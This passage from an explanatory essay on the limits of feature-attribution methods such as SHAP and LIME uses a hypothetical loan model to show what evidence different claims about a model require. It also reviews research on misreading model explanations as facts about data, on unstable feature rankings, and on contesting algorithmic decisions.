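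Letting an attribution belong to a group of features removes the error. The product needs only one group, which contains both features and contributes 0.4. The sum 0.25·x1 + 0.4·x2 needs two groups of one feature each, so grouped attributions distinguish the two functions at the input where SHAP can't. You et al. prove that any polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups.

SHAP falls short for a different reason in each set of results. Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions don't determine how the model behaves, and You and colleagues show that lists of single features can't describe some behaviour. A richer kind of explanation solves the second problem, but better scores for single features would not. Sum-of-Parts trains a new predictor around an existing network. For each input, the predictor chooses up to 20 groups of features and adds up the network's weighted predictions from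 those groups. The groups change from one input to the next, so anyone making a general claim would still have to find out which groups recur.

### Five claims about a loan model

Some kinds of general claim depend more on the four premises than others. For example, a model might approve everyone with an income of at least 30,000, except in the harbour district, where the minimum is 40,000.

*Location changes at least one decision.* One example is enough to prove this. The model rejects a harbour applicant earning 35,000 but approves the same application with a different district. A counterfactual explanation that changes only the district provides this pair of inputs, and anyone with access to the model can check it in two runs. The claim holds whether or not the applicant is typical, and regardless of what other explanations show.

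A claim of this kind may be of little use to the person concerned. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider applicants who think a decision was wrong and want it reversed. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the chance of approval, and the applicant rightly thinks this makes no sense. If LIME's surrogate fits well enough, the model must be wrong somewhere near this applicant. But most models are wrong somewhere, and this applicant's rejection could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and anchors. They recommend showing applicants the data used about them and letting them run the model with alternative values, which could reveal that a mistake in the records caused the rejection.

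*Location changes the decision for about 4% of applicants.* This claim needs a random sample. Suppose the bank takes 1,000 random applicants, runs the model on each with and without a harbour address, and finds that 40 decisions change. The estimate is 4%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Counting the explanations that mention location instead would bias the estimate. If the explanations missed half the affected applicants and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the estimate would be about 3%, even with a very large sample. The bank could correct for this if it knew both error rates, but measuring them would mean running the model on the changed applications anyway.

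*Location never changes the decision for anyone earning over 40,000.* This claim is true of the model, but 1,000 successful checks would show only that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of such applicants. The bank needs a guarantee for the whole region. If someone proves from the model's weights that it approves everyone with an income of at least 40,000, that rule is an anchor with 100% precision, and the claim follows. Günther and colleagues find the same sharp difference, with perfect anchors being informative even about trees of unlimited depth. Such proofs are easy for a rule this simple but often very hard for a neural network.

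*A rejected harbour applicant earning 33,000 would be approved with 5,000 more.* The decision doesn't change near 33,000, so a local surrogate gives income a slope of zero, and a reader might conclude that income is irrelevant. Running the model at 38,000 still produces a rejection, so the claim is false, but running it at 40,000 produces an approval. The difficulty is choosing the right input to run. If the model also used the ratio of debt to income, the query would have to lower that ratio as well as raise income.

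*The model applies the harbour rule by the same mechanism for everyone.* A network could subtract 10,000 from the income of harbour applicants and then compare everyone with a single threshold of 30,000, or it could choose between two thresholds by district. Explanations computed only from the decisions can't distinguish these networks, so researchers would have to change parts inside them. Raising the 30,000 threshold would affect harbour applicants in the first network but not in the second. Researchers would have to repeat this experiment across districts and incomes to show that the mechanism is general. Comparing circuit diagrams is a weaker test, because circuits in language models can look different and still do the same job.

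### From the model to the world

All five claims are about the model. They don't by themselves support a claim about borrowers, such as that a higher income makes people less likely to default, because an explanation can describe the model correctly even if the model is wrong about borrowers.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model. One paper concluded that its SHAP values showed what really makes hotel guests satisfied and advised managers accordingly.

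Ragodos and colleagues tested how often such conclusions would be right by simulating data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. They made the task easy, with linear effects, independent features and accurate models. SHAP and LIME still typically failed to match the true effects, even in direction, and did worse as the number of features grew.

Part of the reason is that, for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Suppose each extra 10,000 of income lowers the risk of default by two percentage points. Someone earning 10,000 less than average then has a SHAP value of +2 points for income, and someone earning 10,000 more than average has −2 points. A reader who takes the sign as the direction of the effect will be wrong about everyone with a below-average income. Dividing each value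 by the distance from the average gives −2 points per 10,000 for both people. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction and averaging the explanations of several accurate models both helped, but neither fully solved the problem. They conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses about the data, then test those hypotheses by other means.

Another problem is that equally accurate models can rely on different features. Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so a model can predict defaults about equally well by relying mostly on either one. Caraker and colleagues point out that retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed can then change which feature SHAP ranks first. If two features are interchangeable in the data, each comes first about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public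 datasets they surveyed.

They also prove that no ranking can order every feature without ties, stay the same after retraining and still match each model. If one model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio, a single ranking of the two has to be wrong about one of the models. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but interchangeable features are then tied.

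Caraker and colleagues compare a report that names income as the main reason for a rejection to a coin flip. That comparison is too strong if the report is about the model the bank used, because it may describe that model correctly. But the report is not evidence that income matters more than debt to whether people repay. Even the averaged ranking only describes what models tend to learn from this dataset, which could reflect how the bank chose its past borrowers.

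Disagreement between equally good models can still be evidence about an individual case. Freiesleben and colleagues consider models produced by the same training process, with nothing to favour one over another. Suppose 70% of them reject an applicant and 30% approve. Assuming the information in the applicant's file is correct, either the 70% or the 30% are wrong, depending on which decision that information warrants, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The applicant could use this to challenge the rejection without an explanation of any of the models.
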